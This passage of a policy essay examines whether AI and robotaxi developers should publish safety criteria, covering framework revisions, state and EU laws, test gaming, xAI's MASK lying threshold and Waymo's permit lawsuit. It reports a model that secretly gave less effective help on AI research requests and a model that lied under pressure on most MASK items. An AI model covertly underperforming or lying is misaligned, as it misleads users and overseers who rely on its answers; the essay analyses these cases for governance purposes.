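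Critics have had more success in getting unclear wording changed. After readers pointed out two unclear passages in version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy, the company rewrote them within six weeks, while noting that neither edit significantly changed the substance. OpenAI promised to make its meaning more explicit in future versions of its framework, but it was referring to its own interpretation, under which fewer models need the safeguards. A complaint about an apparent breach can therefore lead to a clearer but weaker rule.

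Anthropic moved faster in June 2026 over a different kind of disclosure. Its system card for Claude Fable 5 revealed that the model would give less effective help with requests aimed at developing frontier AI models, without telling the user. After what Willison, in *Anthropic Walks Back Policy That Could Have 'Sabotaged' AI Researchers Using Claude*, calls a "huge outcry", Anthropic apologised and made the restriction visible, but kept it in place. The people complaining were customers who might have been getting worse answers without knowing it, and the fix was easy. By contrast, few customers will notice which insiders a security standard excludes, and restoring the old standard could have delayed a launch.

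The complaints about criteria may still have had an effect. A developer may keep some promises because it expects critics to notice if it breaks them, and outsiders won't see the breaches it decided against. Published criteria also let people ask better questions. In July, reporters and advocates could ask OpenAI whether its models had met a specific definition that carried a specific consequence, and readers could see that the company hadn't answered.

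### What the law adds

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. The developer chooses most of the criteria and may change them, but must publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. It may redact information to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws, but must describe what kind of information it removed and why. The law also prohibits misleading statements about compliance.

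This helps with quiet revisions. If OpenAI dropped its fine-tuning tests today and the change counted as material, it would have to give a reason. But it would have until 30 days after the change to do so. If the law had applied in May 2025, Anthropic could have lowered its security standard on 14 May, launched Claude Opus 4 on 22 May and waited until 13 June to tell anyone. Anthropic did better than the law would have required.

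SB 53 also lets the Attorney General respond to an outside allegation by seeking a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation. Gallagher compares this maximum with OpenAI's valuation of $730 billion, which is more than 700,000 times as large. Nobody has the job of deciding what a disputed clause means before the developer releases the model, so OpenAI could act on its own reading of "in conjunction with" and wait to see whether the state objected.

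New York's RAISE Act also requires developers to publish safety frameworks and follow them. The version Governor Kathy Hochul announced in December 2025 allows penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Both states' laws may face a federal challenge. In March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override state AI laws, and it did not propose a federal requirement for safety frameworks to replace them.

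The European Union relies more on confidential review. Companies that sign its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, a voluntary way of showing that they comply with the EU's AI Act, must give the regulator their full framework. When they update it, they must also send a log of what changed and why. They have to publish only a summary, and only if this is needed to assess or reduce the risks, so an official could catch a revision that outsiders never see. The Act's fines for developers of these models can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

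All three regimes mainly check a developer against rules that it wrote for itself. Johnston called California's minimum standard low for this reason, since developers must "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice" and be honest about it. Dean Ball, a writer on AI policy whom Gallagher quotes, sees this flexibility as a possible strength, because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to settle on the best standard. Gallagher's alternative is modelled on US accounting, where companies don't write the rules that their auditors apply. A specialist nonprofit writes them, overseen by a federal regulator, but no body has that role in AI yet.

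### Whether legal force makes the documents thinner

A law that punishes companies for breaking promises may also encourage them to make fewer. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher calls it "significantly thinner" than the Responsible Scaling Policy, with tiers of risk but no binding safeguards. The state could then enforce the vague framework, but not the more detailed policy. Gallagher expects other developers to copy this arrangement.

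Anthropic held that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain its voluntary policy and could go further than the law. A company may reasonably want a separate voluntary document so that it can try out ideas in public without risking a lawsuit each time one fails. But that is a weak reason to leave the safeguards out of the enforceable document, since they are what an outsider would most want the state to enforce.

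The size of the fine probably doesn't explain the difference. If $1 million is too small to deter a breach, as Gallagher argues, it is also too small to make a company rewrite its policy. Anthropic may have worried more about a court finding that it had broken a safety law, which customers and governments would remember, or its lawyers may have been cautious. Legal force can't fully explain thinner documents either, because two months later Anthropic dropped the pause promise from its voluntary policy, which SB 53 didn't require it to follow.

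Regulators avoid part of this problem for robotaxis by setting some of the requirements themselves. California's 25,000-mile rule for changing a permit may be a weak test, but a company can't loosen it by revising its own published criteria.

### A comment period before changes take effect

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt replied to Greenblatt's post that he wasn't sure lowering a standard at the last minute is always wrong, because a company often understands a risk better as the decision approaches. An unbiased company might then conclude that its old standard was too strict. Greenblatt answered that much of the value of a published policy lies in letting people comment and press for improvements, which they can't do if the company changes it just before applying it. Cotton-Barratt then suggested that developers commit to a public comment period before any change takes effect, and thought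 that even a short one might help.

Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy already promised to publish changes before they took effect, but it set no minimum time between the two. A 30-day minimum would have delayed the insider exclusion until 13 June, three weeks after Claude Opus 4 launched. Anthropic would have had to meet the old standard at launch, use temporary measures that gave equivalent protection, or postpone the launch. OpenAI would have faced a similar choice in April 2025, when it changed its framework "right before releasing o3", as Mowshowitz notes in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*.

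With a waiting period, a developer would sometimes have to follow a rule it has good reason to think is mistaken. It could make this less common by applying the waiting period only when it loosens a criterion. But deciding which changes are looser can be difficult. Anthropic's 2026 revision of its biological weapons threshold, for example, seemed stricter in one respect and looser in another. A sensible default would be to wait whenever it is unclear whether a change loosens a criterion.

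A comment period also has to cover reinterpretations of existing criteria, or developers can easily avoid it. On the day it released GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI announced what the unchanged wording of its framework had been intended to mean, and critics had no chance to respond first. The Midas Project argued that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. A developer could commit to following the stricter reading of an ambiguous criterion until the comment period on a clarification ends. Under that rule, OpenAI would have needed either the safeguards or better evidence about autonomy before using GPT-5.3-Codex widely inside the company.

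## Whether publication leads developers to game their own criteria

A comment period protects only the wording of a criterion. A developer can still meet the criterion as written without making anyone safer, as the freeway firm would if it drove its 3 million miles on empty roads at dawn. Critics of publication expect a lot of this gaming, and they can draw on economic theory about why examiners, police forces and bank regulators keep parts of their tests secret.

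### Why examiners keep tests secret

Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, compares pupils facing an exam with drivers who would like to speed. Suppose the police can watch only 20 miles of a 100-mile road, and fine drivers $100 for each watched mile on which they speed. If the police announce which 20 miles they are watching, drivers slow down there and speed on the other 80. If the police keep the location secret, the expected fine is $20 for each mile of speeding. Drivers who gain $10 a mile by speeding will then obey the limit on the whole road, but those who gain $30 a mile will speed on all of it, including the 20 miles where an announcement would have slowed them down.

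Keeping the content of a test secret makes people prepare for everything only if they already care enough about the penalty for failing. Lazear therefore recommends announcing the exact requirements to pupils who find learning hard, and keeping the standard vaguer for more able ones.

Secrecy can also stop people from putting all their effort into whatever is easiest. Ederer, Holden and Meyer (2018), in *Gaming and strategic opacity in incentive provision*, model a worker who has two tasks and knows, unlike the employer, which is easier. Suppose a robotaxi firm hires a contractor for ten weeks to improve how its cars handle construction zones and emergency vehicles. If the firm awards 2 points for each week of progress on either task, every split earns 20 points, so the contractor works only on the easier one. The firm can instead announce that it will award 3 points a week for one task and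 1 for the other, and will toss a coin at the end to decide which task gets 3. Ten weeks on a single task would then earn 30 points or 10, while five weeks on each would earn 20 however the coin lands. A contractor who dislikes risk will move towards an even split.

The contractor will also want higher pay for any risk that remains. Ederer and colleagues prove that some transparent contract does better if the worker has no private knowledge of which task is easier, if the worker isn't risk-averse enough to work on both tasks, or if the employer has little need for balanced effort. Their examples of gaming include American law schools, which knew the weights *US News* used to rank them. Some shrank their full-time classes to raise their students' median test score.

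Bank regulation is a closer parallel to safety testing. In its annual stress test, the Federal Reserve estimates how much large banks would lose in a severe recession, and uses the result to set part of the capital they must hold. Leitner and Williams (2020), in *Model Secrecy and Stress Tests*, imagine a bank that understands its own risks better than the regulator does and wants to take more risk than is good for society. If the regulator reveals its model, the bank can look for assets whose risk the model underestimates, and buy them even when it knows they are dangerous. Keeping the model secret hides these gaps, but the bank may then turn down useful loans for fear that the model will get their risk wrong.

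The regulator can reassure a nervous bank by making the secret test easier to pass. This works badly if banks differ a lot and must all meet the same pass mark, because a mark low enough to reassure the cautious banks also lets the reckless ones take too much risk. Leitner and Williams find that the regulator should reveal the model used in the test in that case.

The Federal Reserve described its stress test models only in broad terms until 2018, but has released more detail since 2019. Banking groups sued for more transparency in December 2024, according to 鲍 in *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. *Enhanced Transparency and Public Accountability of the Supervisory Stress Test Models* (2025) proposed that the Fed publish full documentation of the models every year and take public comment on the recession scenarios and on any major change to the models. The Fed argued that banks would be able to plan better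 and might lend more. The board approved the final rules by six votes to one in September 2026, according to Campbell (2026) in *Fed finalizes stress test reforms, takes comment on scenarios*.

Governor Michael Barr cast the vote against. Barr (2025), in *Statement on Proposals to Enhance the Transparency and Public Accountability*, had predicted that banks would buy riskier assets where the published models underestimate losses, and take out temporary hedges that reduce losses in the test but that they couldn't realistically maintain in a crisis. He complained that the Fed had accepted in its proposal that gaming would increase but didn't try to estimate by how much, and pointed out that the Fed can't "un-disclose" a model. The final rules are too new for anyone to have measured how banks respond.

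### A developer already knows its own test

In each of these theories, one party sets a test for another, whereas a developer that writes its own expansion criterion already knows what it is. Waymo can't prevent gaming by keeping its collision target from the public, because the people who could game the target work for Waymo and would learn nothing new if it were published.

Keeping test scenarios secret can still help prevent gaming, whether the company or an outsider writes them. The freeway firm's testers could hide 500 construction-zone scenarios from the engineers who write the driving software, so that the engineers have to improve it generally rather than tune it to the test. An outside laboratory could also write the scenarios and hide them from the whole company. In both cases, the firm could still publish its criterion, such as requiring a release to handle 99% of the hidden scenarios.

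Critics can still make a narrower argument, that publishing a criterion gives managers more reason to arrange a pass by whatever means are available. Investors, customers and regulators will see the result, so passing is more rewarding and failing is more damaging.

But a company with an unpublished criterion has less need to game it, since it can waive it instead. A manager who seeks out 3 million quiet miles probably works for a firm that wouldn't launch without them. Some gaming may therefore be a sign that a criterion constrains the company, and fewer complaints about gaming wouldn't prove that an internal criterion works better.

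### Gaming the 3-million-mile test

Suppose the freeway firm's cars aren't ready, and would average one injury crash per million miles on the roads they are meant to serve. In an honest test, they would have a 5% chance of driving 3 million miles without an injury crash. The firm can raise that chance without making the cars safer.

If a developer makes up to ten fresh attempts, its chance of passing at least once is 1 − (1 − e^(−3))^10, or about 40%. Testing on roads that are half as dangerous cuts the expected number of crashes from 3 to 1.5. A single attempt then has an e^(−1.5), or about 22%, chance of passing, and the chance of passing at least once in ten attempts is about 92%. The table also includes two other tricks, based on the assumptions that other drivers cause 60% of the injury crashes and that safety drivers who take over in time prevent 90% of them.

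| What the firm does | Chance that unready cars pass | Published counting rule that stops it |
|---|---|---|
| Makes one honest attempt | 5% | None needed |
| Makes up to ten fresh attempts | 40% | All attempts go into one record |
| Tests on roads half as dangerous | 22% | Test miles must match the planned service by road, hour and weather |
| Makes ten attempts on those roads | 92% | Both of the above |
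| Leaves out crashes that other drivers cause | 30% | Every injury crash counts, whoever caused it |
| Ignores crashes that safety drivers prevent | 74% | A takeover counts if simulation predicts an injury crash without it |

A ban on repeated attempts would punish a firm for finding and fixing a fault after a crash, even though the repaired system is different from the one that crashed. The 40% figure assumes that nothing improves between attempts. If all the miles go into one record, a firm with one injury crash needs about 4.7 million miles to support the same upper bound as 3 million miles without one. Unready cars that can pass at either threshold do so about 7.6% of the time, which is much closer to the original 5%.

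The firm may reasonably object that its repair has made the old miles irrelevant. It could then start again under a rule that requires more clean miles in each attempt. If the rule allowed ten attempts, each would need about 5.3 million clean miles to keep the overall chance of passing unready cars at 5%.

Matching the test miles to the planned service is harder, because a careful firm has good reasons to begin on easy roads. The rule allows this, since it only determines which miles count. If the firm also publishes a breakdown of its miles, a highway engineer can see that, for example, half of them were driven before sunrise. When the firm decides which miles count, it should also decide which software releases count. Aurora's two load percentages show how much even a fair choice of releases can matter.

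An internal handbook could contain the same rules, but nobody outside would know if managers dropped one halfway through the test.

How much the firm publishes also affects whether gaming pays. Suppose the launch is worth $100 million to the firm, and moving the test to quieter roads raises the chance of passing by 17 percentage points. The trick is then worth $17 million. If the firm has published the threshold, the difference between a visible pass and a visible failure might be worth another $40 million, which raises the value of the trick to about $24 million. Now suppose the firm also publishes its miles by road type. If outsiders then have a 50% chance of noticing the trick, and exposure would cost the firm $50 million, the expected loss is $25 million and the trick no longer pays.

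These figures are invented, and slightly different ones would reverse the result. But publishing only the threshold is perhaps the worst of the three choices, because it increases a firm's temptation to game its criteria without bringing much scrutiny.

### xAI's limit on lying

In August 2025 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, published a safety framework with an unusually clear threshold. As Gallagher describes it, xAI could not deploy a model that lied more than 50% of the time on MASK, a benchmark that tests whether pressure makes a model contradict its apparent beliefs. One week later xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9%. The company replied that the threshold did not apply because it had designed the model for coding.

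xAI narrowed its criterion once it had a model that failed, much as OpenAI did when it called its framework "ambiguous". This wasn't gaming in the strict sense, because xAI did not meet the letter of its criterion. The reply has some merit, since a test of lying in conversation may reveal little about a model that mostly edits code. But Gallagher argues that the risk of losing control is, if anything, greater for models that act on their own, as coding models often do. xAI could also have written the exception into its framework a week earlier. A counting rule that listed which models had to take the test would have settled before the release whether this one did.

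xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking with a score of 49%. (Gallagher calls this an honesty rate but also places it just below the threshold, so it is presumably the rate of lying.) A score one point inside the limit looks suspicious. xAI may have adjusted the model until it passed and then stopped, or tested several versions and released the one that scored best. It may also have obtained the score without trying to.

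One result isn't enough to tell these explanations apart. Gaming around a threshold is easier to detect when there are many cases. For example, a US tax on inefficient cars changes at thresholds such as 22.5 and 21.5 miles per gallon, and far more car models have ratings at or just above these thresholds than chance would produce. xAI has released too few AI models for a comparison like that.

The score is also weak evidence of which side of the limit the model is really on. On a test with 1,000 independent questions, a model that lies exactly half the time would score 49% or less about 27% of the time. xAI could have reduced this risk by requiring a score of 47% or less, which the same model would reach only about 3% of the time. Such a margin makes a lucky pass less likely, though a company could still train its model to do well on the test.

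### Pressure on the people who assess risk

MASK produces a score, but many thresholds in safety frameworks depend on staff deciding what a model can do. Gallagher quotes Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of the Responsible Scaling Policy at Anthropic, as saying that the old policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that the company's systems lacked the relevant capabilities. If Anthropic had found that a model crossed one of the higher thresholds, the policy would have called for a slowdown while competitors kept building. Karnofsky did not believe that Anthropic had made any unreasonable judgments.

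This is strong evidence that the pressure existed, because Karnofsky was close to the decisions and was writing about his own employer. It is weaker evidence about the harm, because he was explaining why Anthropic should abandon the old policy and so had a reason to emphasise its drawbacks. He also had a reason to defend his colleagues' judgement, and people don't always notice when pressure has affected them.

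Publication probably caused only part of the pressure. Staff had reason to dread the slowdown itself, which an internal rule could also have imposed. But Anthropic could have dropped an internal rule without embarrassment, so publishing the rule made the threat of a slowdown more believable.

Karnofsky also described a problem similar to the contractor's in the coin-toss example. Anthropic's staff concentrated on a few security measures that seemed especially important for reaching ASL-3, such as limits on how fast data can leave its systems. He worried that they had neglected duller work that would have protected the company against a wider range of attacks. But he credited the policy with making Anthropic's models harder to jailbreak, because it got many busy teams to work towards one declared goal.

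Anthropic's solution was to remove most of the penalty for a bad finding. Karnofsky expected the company to find it easier to write honest risk reports once such a finding no longer triggered a pause. He may be right, but the threat of a pause would also have stopped Anthropic from continuing with a dangerous model. A developer could instead make the penalty smaller and more gradual. An assessor has less reason to avoid a finding that would delay a launch by a month than one that might halt development for years.

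### A limit based on perplexity

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed a measure that rival developers could use to limit how capable their models become. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes the plan, in which each company would adopt "common limits" and would not cross one until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. These criteria apply to developing more capable models, but companies could game them in much the same way as criteria for wider deployment.

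Pachocki's measure is perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts text once it has finished pretraining, the first main stage of training. If the model assigns probability *p* to the correct next fragment of text, its loss on that fragment is −ln *p*, and its perplexity is e raised to the average loss. A perplexity of 2 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely fragments.

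OpenAI measures its models' loss on internal code that it keeps out of training. *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (The Rupture Brief, 2026) reports that the loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 (a perplexity of about 2.7), and that OpenAI's models began solving open mathematical problems when the loss reached about 0.76 (a perplexity of about 2.1).

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomed the data and called loss an excellent research tool, but wrote that it has drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss does not capture what a model learns from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that rewards it for good results. The Rupture Brief reports Kaplan's example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o1, which share a loss of about 0.904 but score 127 and 142.5 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities. Any limit on loss that allowed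 GPT-4o would therefore also have allowed o1. Kaplan warned that companies would respond to a limit on pretraining by doing more reinforcement learning, which "may be a more dangerous path".

Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve* estimated the size of this gap using open-weight reasoning models. At a fixed perplexity, the models' scores on a broad index of capabilities rose about 52% as fast as the scores of the best such models, with a 95% confidence interval of 35% to 75%. If the same is true of companies such as OpenAI, which Ivanov considers far from certain, capping perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress. The developers in this sample had no cap to get around. A cap would give them more reason to invest in reinforcement learning, so it might well slow progress by less.

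A company that wants to stay under a limit of this kind has to make its model look weak. Since each company measures perplexity on its own code, one close to the limit could switch to messier code, which any model would predict less well. Keeping the limit secret from the public wouldn't help, because the companies bound by it would still have to know it. It might help if the companies fixed the test code before training begins, capped a measure of the finished model as well, and let an outsider check both. Neither of OpenAI's essays on the subject named an outside verifier, according to The Rupture Brief, whereas Kaplan's reply included evaluators who work inside the companies.

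Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls perplexity a good candidate for one measure of progress among others. That is less demanding than using it as a limit, because a company has little reason to distort a number that doesn't trigger any action. Perplexity could therefore be useful for tracking AI progress and still make a poor limit.

### Unpublished criteria

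Critics who argue from cases like xAI's that publication causes gaming also need to know how companies treat criteria they keep internal, and there is little evidence on this. One possible source is Cruise, the robotaxi company then owned by General Motors. In August 2023 California allowed it to charge for driverless rides throughout San Francisco at any hour. On 2 October a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which ran her over, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. The DMV suspended the company's driverless permits three weeks later.

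Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published its report in January 2024. The firm found that Cruise staff had tried to show officials the full video, sometimes over a poor internet connection, but had not told them about the dragging. It blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators, and did not find that staff had set out to deceive anyone. Cruise later admitted in a criminal case that it had submitted a false report to federal investigators.

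The Quinn Emanuel report mostly concerns what Cruise told officials after the crash. It doesn't establish that Cruise waived or weakened an internal criterion to expand, so it is weak evidence about how companies treat unpublished criteria. It is more relevant to confidential review, because officials were relying on the company to point out the worst part of the crash.

The loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986 is a better example of managers abandoning an internal limit. On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the booster rockets, recommended not launching below 53°F, the lowest temperature at any previous launch. NASA managers objected, and within hours Thiokol's managers withdrew the recommendation. The shuttle launched the next morning in much colder weather and broke apart, killing all seven people on board. The limit was not a long-standing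 rule, since the engineers had proposed it only that evening, but the managers didn't have to explain to anyone outside why they dropped it.

The public learned about the 53°F limit because a presidential commission investigated the disaster. In xAI's case, a reader needed only the published threshold and the model's score. When companies game or ignore their criteria, outsiders are therefore much more likely to find out if the criteria are public, so counting known cases will make publication look worse than it is.

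## What other developers do with published criteria

Rival developers can also read a published criterion. If the freeway firm announces that it will launch after 3 million miles without an injury crash, a competitor might adopt the same test, or settle for 2 million miles and launch first. The competitor might also use the announcement to estimate how good the firm's cars are and when they will reach the freeway. Most of the evidence on copying comes from AI companies, while the evidence on competitive harm is mostly from robotaxis.

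### How safety frameworks spread

Anthropic published the first safety framework in September 2023, and OpenAI published its own later that year. Frameworks became common only after May 2024, when sixteen companies signed commitments at a summit in Seoul. In *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (AGORA, 2024), each company promised to publish a framework for severe risks by the next summit, which France hosted in February 2025.

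A framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable, explain how the company would keep risks below them, and describe what it would do if a model crossed one. If the company couldn't reduce the risk enough, it would not develop or deploy the model. But each company chose its own thresholds and could base them on a model's abilities, estimates of harm, safeguards, or the setting in which people would use it.

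An update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025) counted at least twelve companies that had published or announced frameworks by November 2025, more than half of them that year. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists twelve: Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, NVIDIA, OpenAI and xAI. All are among the Seoul signers, whose number had grown to twenty. The other eight, including all three from China, had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025).

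Imitation may explain OpenAI's first framework, since the Seoul promise didn't yet exist. The promise better explains most of the others, because so many appeared in the year of the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek, which did not sign, still had no published framework in mid-2026, although they too could read their rivals' frameworks. This comparison probably exaggerates the summit's effect, because companies that already planned to publish had less reason to refuse to sign. And 40% of the signers did not publish a framework despite their public promise to two governments.

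California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026, so it could not have required the frameworks that companies published in 2025, though some companies may have expected such a law. Legal deadlines better explain the later updates. Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI published or updated fuller frameworks as American and European deadlines approached.

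OpenAI has also written a separate document for those laws, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. It overlaps with OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which the company keeps for practices that go beyond the law. Anthropic had already done the same with its Frontier Compliance Framework, and Gallagher expected others to copy the arrangement. But both companies were responding to the same statute, and their lawyers may simply have reached the same conclusion.

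The law can also lead a company to write a framework that the public never sees. Mistral signed both the Seoul commitments and the EU's Code of Practice. The code requires Mistral to give regulators a framework, but in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute was still urging the company to publish a full one.

### Shared structure, different thresholds

The frameworks have similar parts. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) summarises METR's comparison of twelve of them. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, eight had conditions for halting development, and all twelve had some way of holding the company accountable.

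The thresholds vary much more. Meta has three levels of risk, and promises not to release a model at the second and to stop developing one at the third. NVIDIA gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5, while xAI and Magic use benchmark scores. Most frameworks don't give an explicit number for the risk a company will accept, although such numbers are common in aviation and nuclear power.

Hacking shows why thresholds are hard to copy. OpenAI's High level depends on what a model can do, such as automating whole attacks on reasonably well defended targets. Google's threshold depends on whether the model would add expected harm "at severe scale". Anthropic at first postponed setting a threshold for hacking in its Responsible Scaling Policy and then dropped the category, though its compliance framework covers hacking. Anterola and colleagues conclude that OpenAI and Google have roughly the same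 harm in mind, but that a model could reach OpenAI's level without reaching Google's.

One proposal is to compare thresholds by expected harm. The calculation multiplies the number of attacks each year by the chance that each one succeeds and the damage it does, subtracts the harm that would happen without AI, and adjusts for how widely the developer releases the model. Suppose releasing a model to everyone would lead to 2,000 extra attacks a year, of which 5% succeed and do $1 million of damage each. The added harm is $100 million a year. If the developer instead gives the model to 50 vetted organisations, and this reduces exposure by 98%, the added harm falls to $2 million a year. The model's abilities are unchanged, so it would still be at OpenAI's High level, but it might no longer meet Google's threshold.

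To adopt a rival's threshold, a company would therefore also have to adopt the rival's way of measuring. Sometimes nobody has a good enough measure to copy. When Anterola and colleagues applied their method to biological weapons, they found too little evidence to support any number.

Developers can't blame immature science for weaknesses in the parts of their frameworks that don't depend on it. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the nonprofit SaferAI, scored twelve frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%.

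The gap was widest for governance, where a company that copied the best practices would have scored 75%, while the median company scored 20%. Appointing an executive to take charge of risk requires no research and reveals no secrets, yet only Anthropic described such a role in detail. The scores cover only what companies wrote down, and some may do more in practice. Still, when a rival has published a practice that is easy to adopt, most companies haven't added it to their own frameworks.

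### Clauses that depend on rivals

Clauses that let developers relax their criteria when competitors are less careful have spread more easily. METR's 2023 proposal included such a clause, and Stelling and colleagues found that several companies measure the risk from their models relative to competitors. They warned that this could let standards weaken across the industry over time.

OpenAI's clause, from April 2025, applies if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first confirm that the risks had changed, then announce the adjustment and check that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards "more protective", presumably than the other developer's.

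Whether relaxing safeguards adds risk depends on what attackers do. Suppose OpenAI's safeguards stop 99% of attempts to misuse a model, and a rival releases an equally capable model whose safeguards stop only 80%. OpenAI then relaxes its safeguards to 85%, which is still stricter than the rival. If attackers only use the model with the weaker safeguards, the change makes no difference, because 20% of them succeed either way. If each attacker tries both models, and the safeguards fail independently, the share who succeed rises from about 21% to 32%. A third developer with a similar clause could then point to two less careful rivals instead of one.

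Under these clauses, what competitors publish can make a developer's obligations stricter or looser. OpenAI may weaken its safeguards if there is evidence that a rival is careless. If Anthropic has strong evidence that all its competitors have contained the risk, it must match their protections or delay. Competitors could therefore hold Anthropic to a higher standard by publishing such evidence, but one competitor's silence might be enough to free it from the obligation.

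The Future of Life Institute reported in July 2026 that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally as they approached danger thresholds, and that some cited what competitors do. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* points out that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI and that several of the researchers who graded the companies share its concerns. But anyone can check the central claim about Anthropic by comparing its old and new policies.

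It is less clear that the companies copied one another when they weakened their commitments. OpenAI added its clause ten months before Anthropic gave up its promise to pause, but all four companies face the same competition and might have made these changes anyway. Anthropic and OpenAI now say they support the option of slowing or pausing development, but they would do so only if several well-funded companies, including some in China, stopped at the same time on terms that everyone could verify.

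### Safety cases for trucks and taxis

Aurora published its safety case framework, which covers both trucks and passenger vehicles, in August 2021. More than four years later, Beuse wrote in *Guiding the Industry* (2025) that Aurora was the only company to have published one. Waymo staff described their company's approach to safety cases in 2023, so that claim depends on what counts as a published framework, but publishing one clearly hasn't become normal.

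Aurora's methods have had more influence through an industry group, the Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium. In 2025 the group issued a best practice, with contributions from Aurora, for supporting the lowest-level claims in a safety case. These are specific statements that a developer can test. For example, the claim that a truck handles construction zones safely might depend on a narrower claim that it detects a traffic cone from 150 metres away in heavy rain. The guidance works with either of the two common safety case formats.

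Like AI developers, self-driving car developers share the structure of their safety arguments and let each company set its own numbers. Waymo offered its twelve release criteria as a first step towards a standard but left out the targets, so a competitor could adopt all twelve and still accept a crash rate twice as high as Waymo's. California may do more than either company to make safety cases common, because it now requires them for permits.

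### Why silence is hard to interpret

Companies often say that publishing more would help their competitors. Economists call this a proprietary cost. The standard model comes from a 1983 paper by the accounting researcher Robert Verrecchia, summarised in Zhu's *Verrecchia (1983)*. In the model, a manager knows something about the firm's value and can publish or withhold that information. Because publishing is costly, the manager publishes only if the news is good enough.

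If publishing cost nothing, investors would take a firm's silence as a sign of very poor results. They know that each firm has results, so the firm with the best results would publish them. The next best would then publish to avoid being grouped with worse firms, and so on until only the worst firm stayed silent. If publishing has a cost, this process stops partway.

Suppose a robotaxi firm's freeway results could make it worth anything from $0 to $100 million, with every value equally likely, and publishing them would cost it $10 million because rivals would learn from them. Investors value a silent firm at the average worth of all silent firms. If every firm worth less than $*x* million stays silent, that average is $*x*/2 million. A firm worth $*x* million would end up with *x* − 10 million dollars if it published and *x*/2 million if it didn't, and these are equal when *x* is 20. Firms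 worth less than $20 million therefore stay silent, and investors value each of them at $10 million.

A silent firm in this example might be worth $1 million or $19 million. The firm worth $19 million stays silent because the cost of publishing would leave it with $9 million, which is less than investors already think it is worth. If the cost rises to $30 million, the cut-off rises to $60 million, and even some firms with above-average results stay silent.

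Outsiders also have to guess how much disclosure would hurt a firm, and a firm with bad results has good reason to exaggerate the harm. If the firm discloses the information later, outsiders still can't tell why it waited. The information may have become less useful to rivals as it aged, or a manager may have held back bad news in the hope that good news would soon offset it. The best check is probably whether competitors publish the same kind of information and whether doing so seems to hurt them.

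### Waymo's permit application

Waymo tested the competitive argument in court after applying to the California DMV in early 2021 for a permit to deploy its cars. In October somebody asked the DMV for the records, and Waymo blacked out large parts of them, including some of the DMV's own questions. GovTech's *Waymo Sues DMV to Keep Robotaxi Safety Data Secret*, a reprinted Los Angeles Times report, says the material Waymo wanted to hide included its plans for handling emergencies, what it would do if a car drove somewhere it wasn't supposed to go, the limits on its cars in San Francisco's tunnels, tight curves and steep hills, and descriptions of crashes.

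The requester, who has not been publicly identified, challenged the redactions. Waymo agreed to release some of the material and then, on 21 January 2022, sued the DMV to keep the rest confidential. It argued in the complaint, quoted in Kennedy's law journal post, that competitors would gain "unique insight" into its approach and strategy. It also predicted a "chilling effect across the industry", because companies would be less willing to develop the technology in California if the state released their trade secrets.

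In *Waymo LLC v. California Department of Motor Vehicles* (2022), the Sacramento County Superior Court granted a preliminary injunction on 22 February. The judge found that Waymo was very likely to win and that releasing the material in the meantime would do it great harm. But the DMV did not oppose the injunction, and the requester never appeared. Under California law, a company can't use the trade secret privilege to conceal fraud or cause injustice. The court had no evidence of either, and a requester who couldn't read the redacted passages would have struggled to provide any.

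The law firm O'Hagan Meyer (2022) noted that the court might still order Waymo's material released after further proceedings. The final outcome is unclear, and Fenwick's *Finding the Balance Between Protecting Trade Secrets and Public Safety Disclosures* (February 2026) still mentions only the injunction. The case is weak evidence that publication would have hurt Waymo, because the court relied on uncontested declarations from Waymo.

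Some of the redactions are easier to defend than others. A detailed account of how Waymo's cars and support staff recover from a failure might save a competitor years of work. That would hurt Waymo, although it might make the competitor's passengers safer. Descriptions of crashes reveal much less, and Waymo now provides detailed ones in its reports to NHTSA.

Fenwick proposes that companies leave confidential information out of their permit applications. That would avoid lawsuits like Waymo's, but the DMV would have to decide with less evidence.

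### Tesla's crash reports

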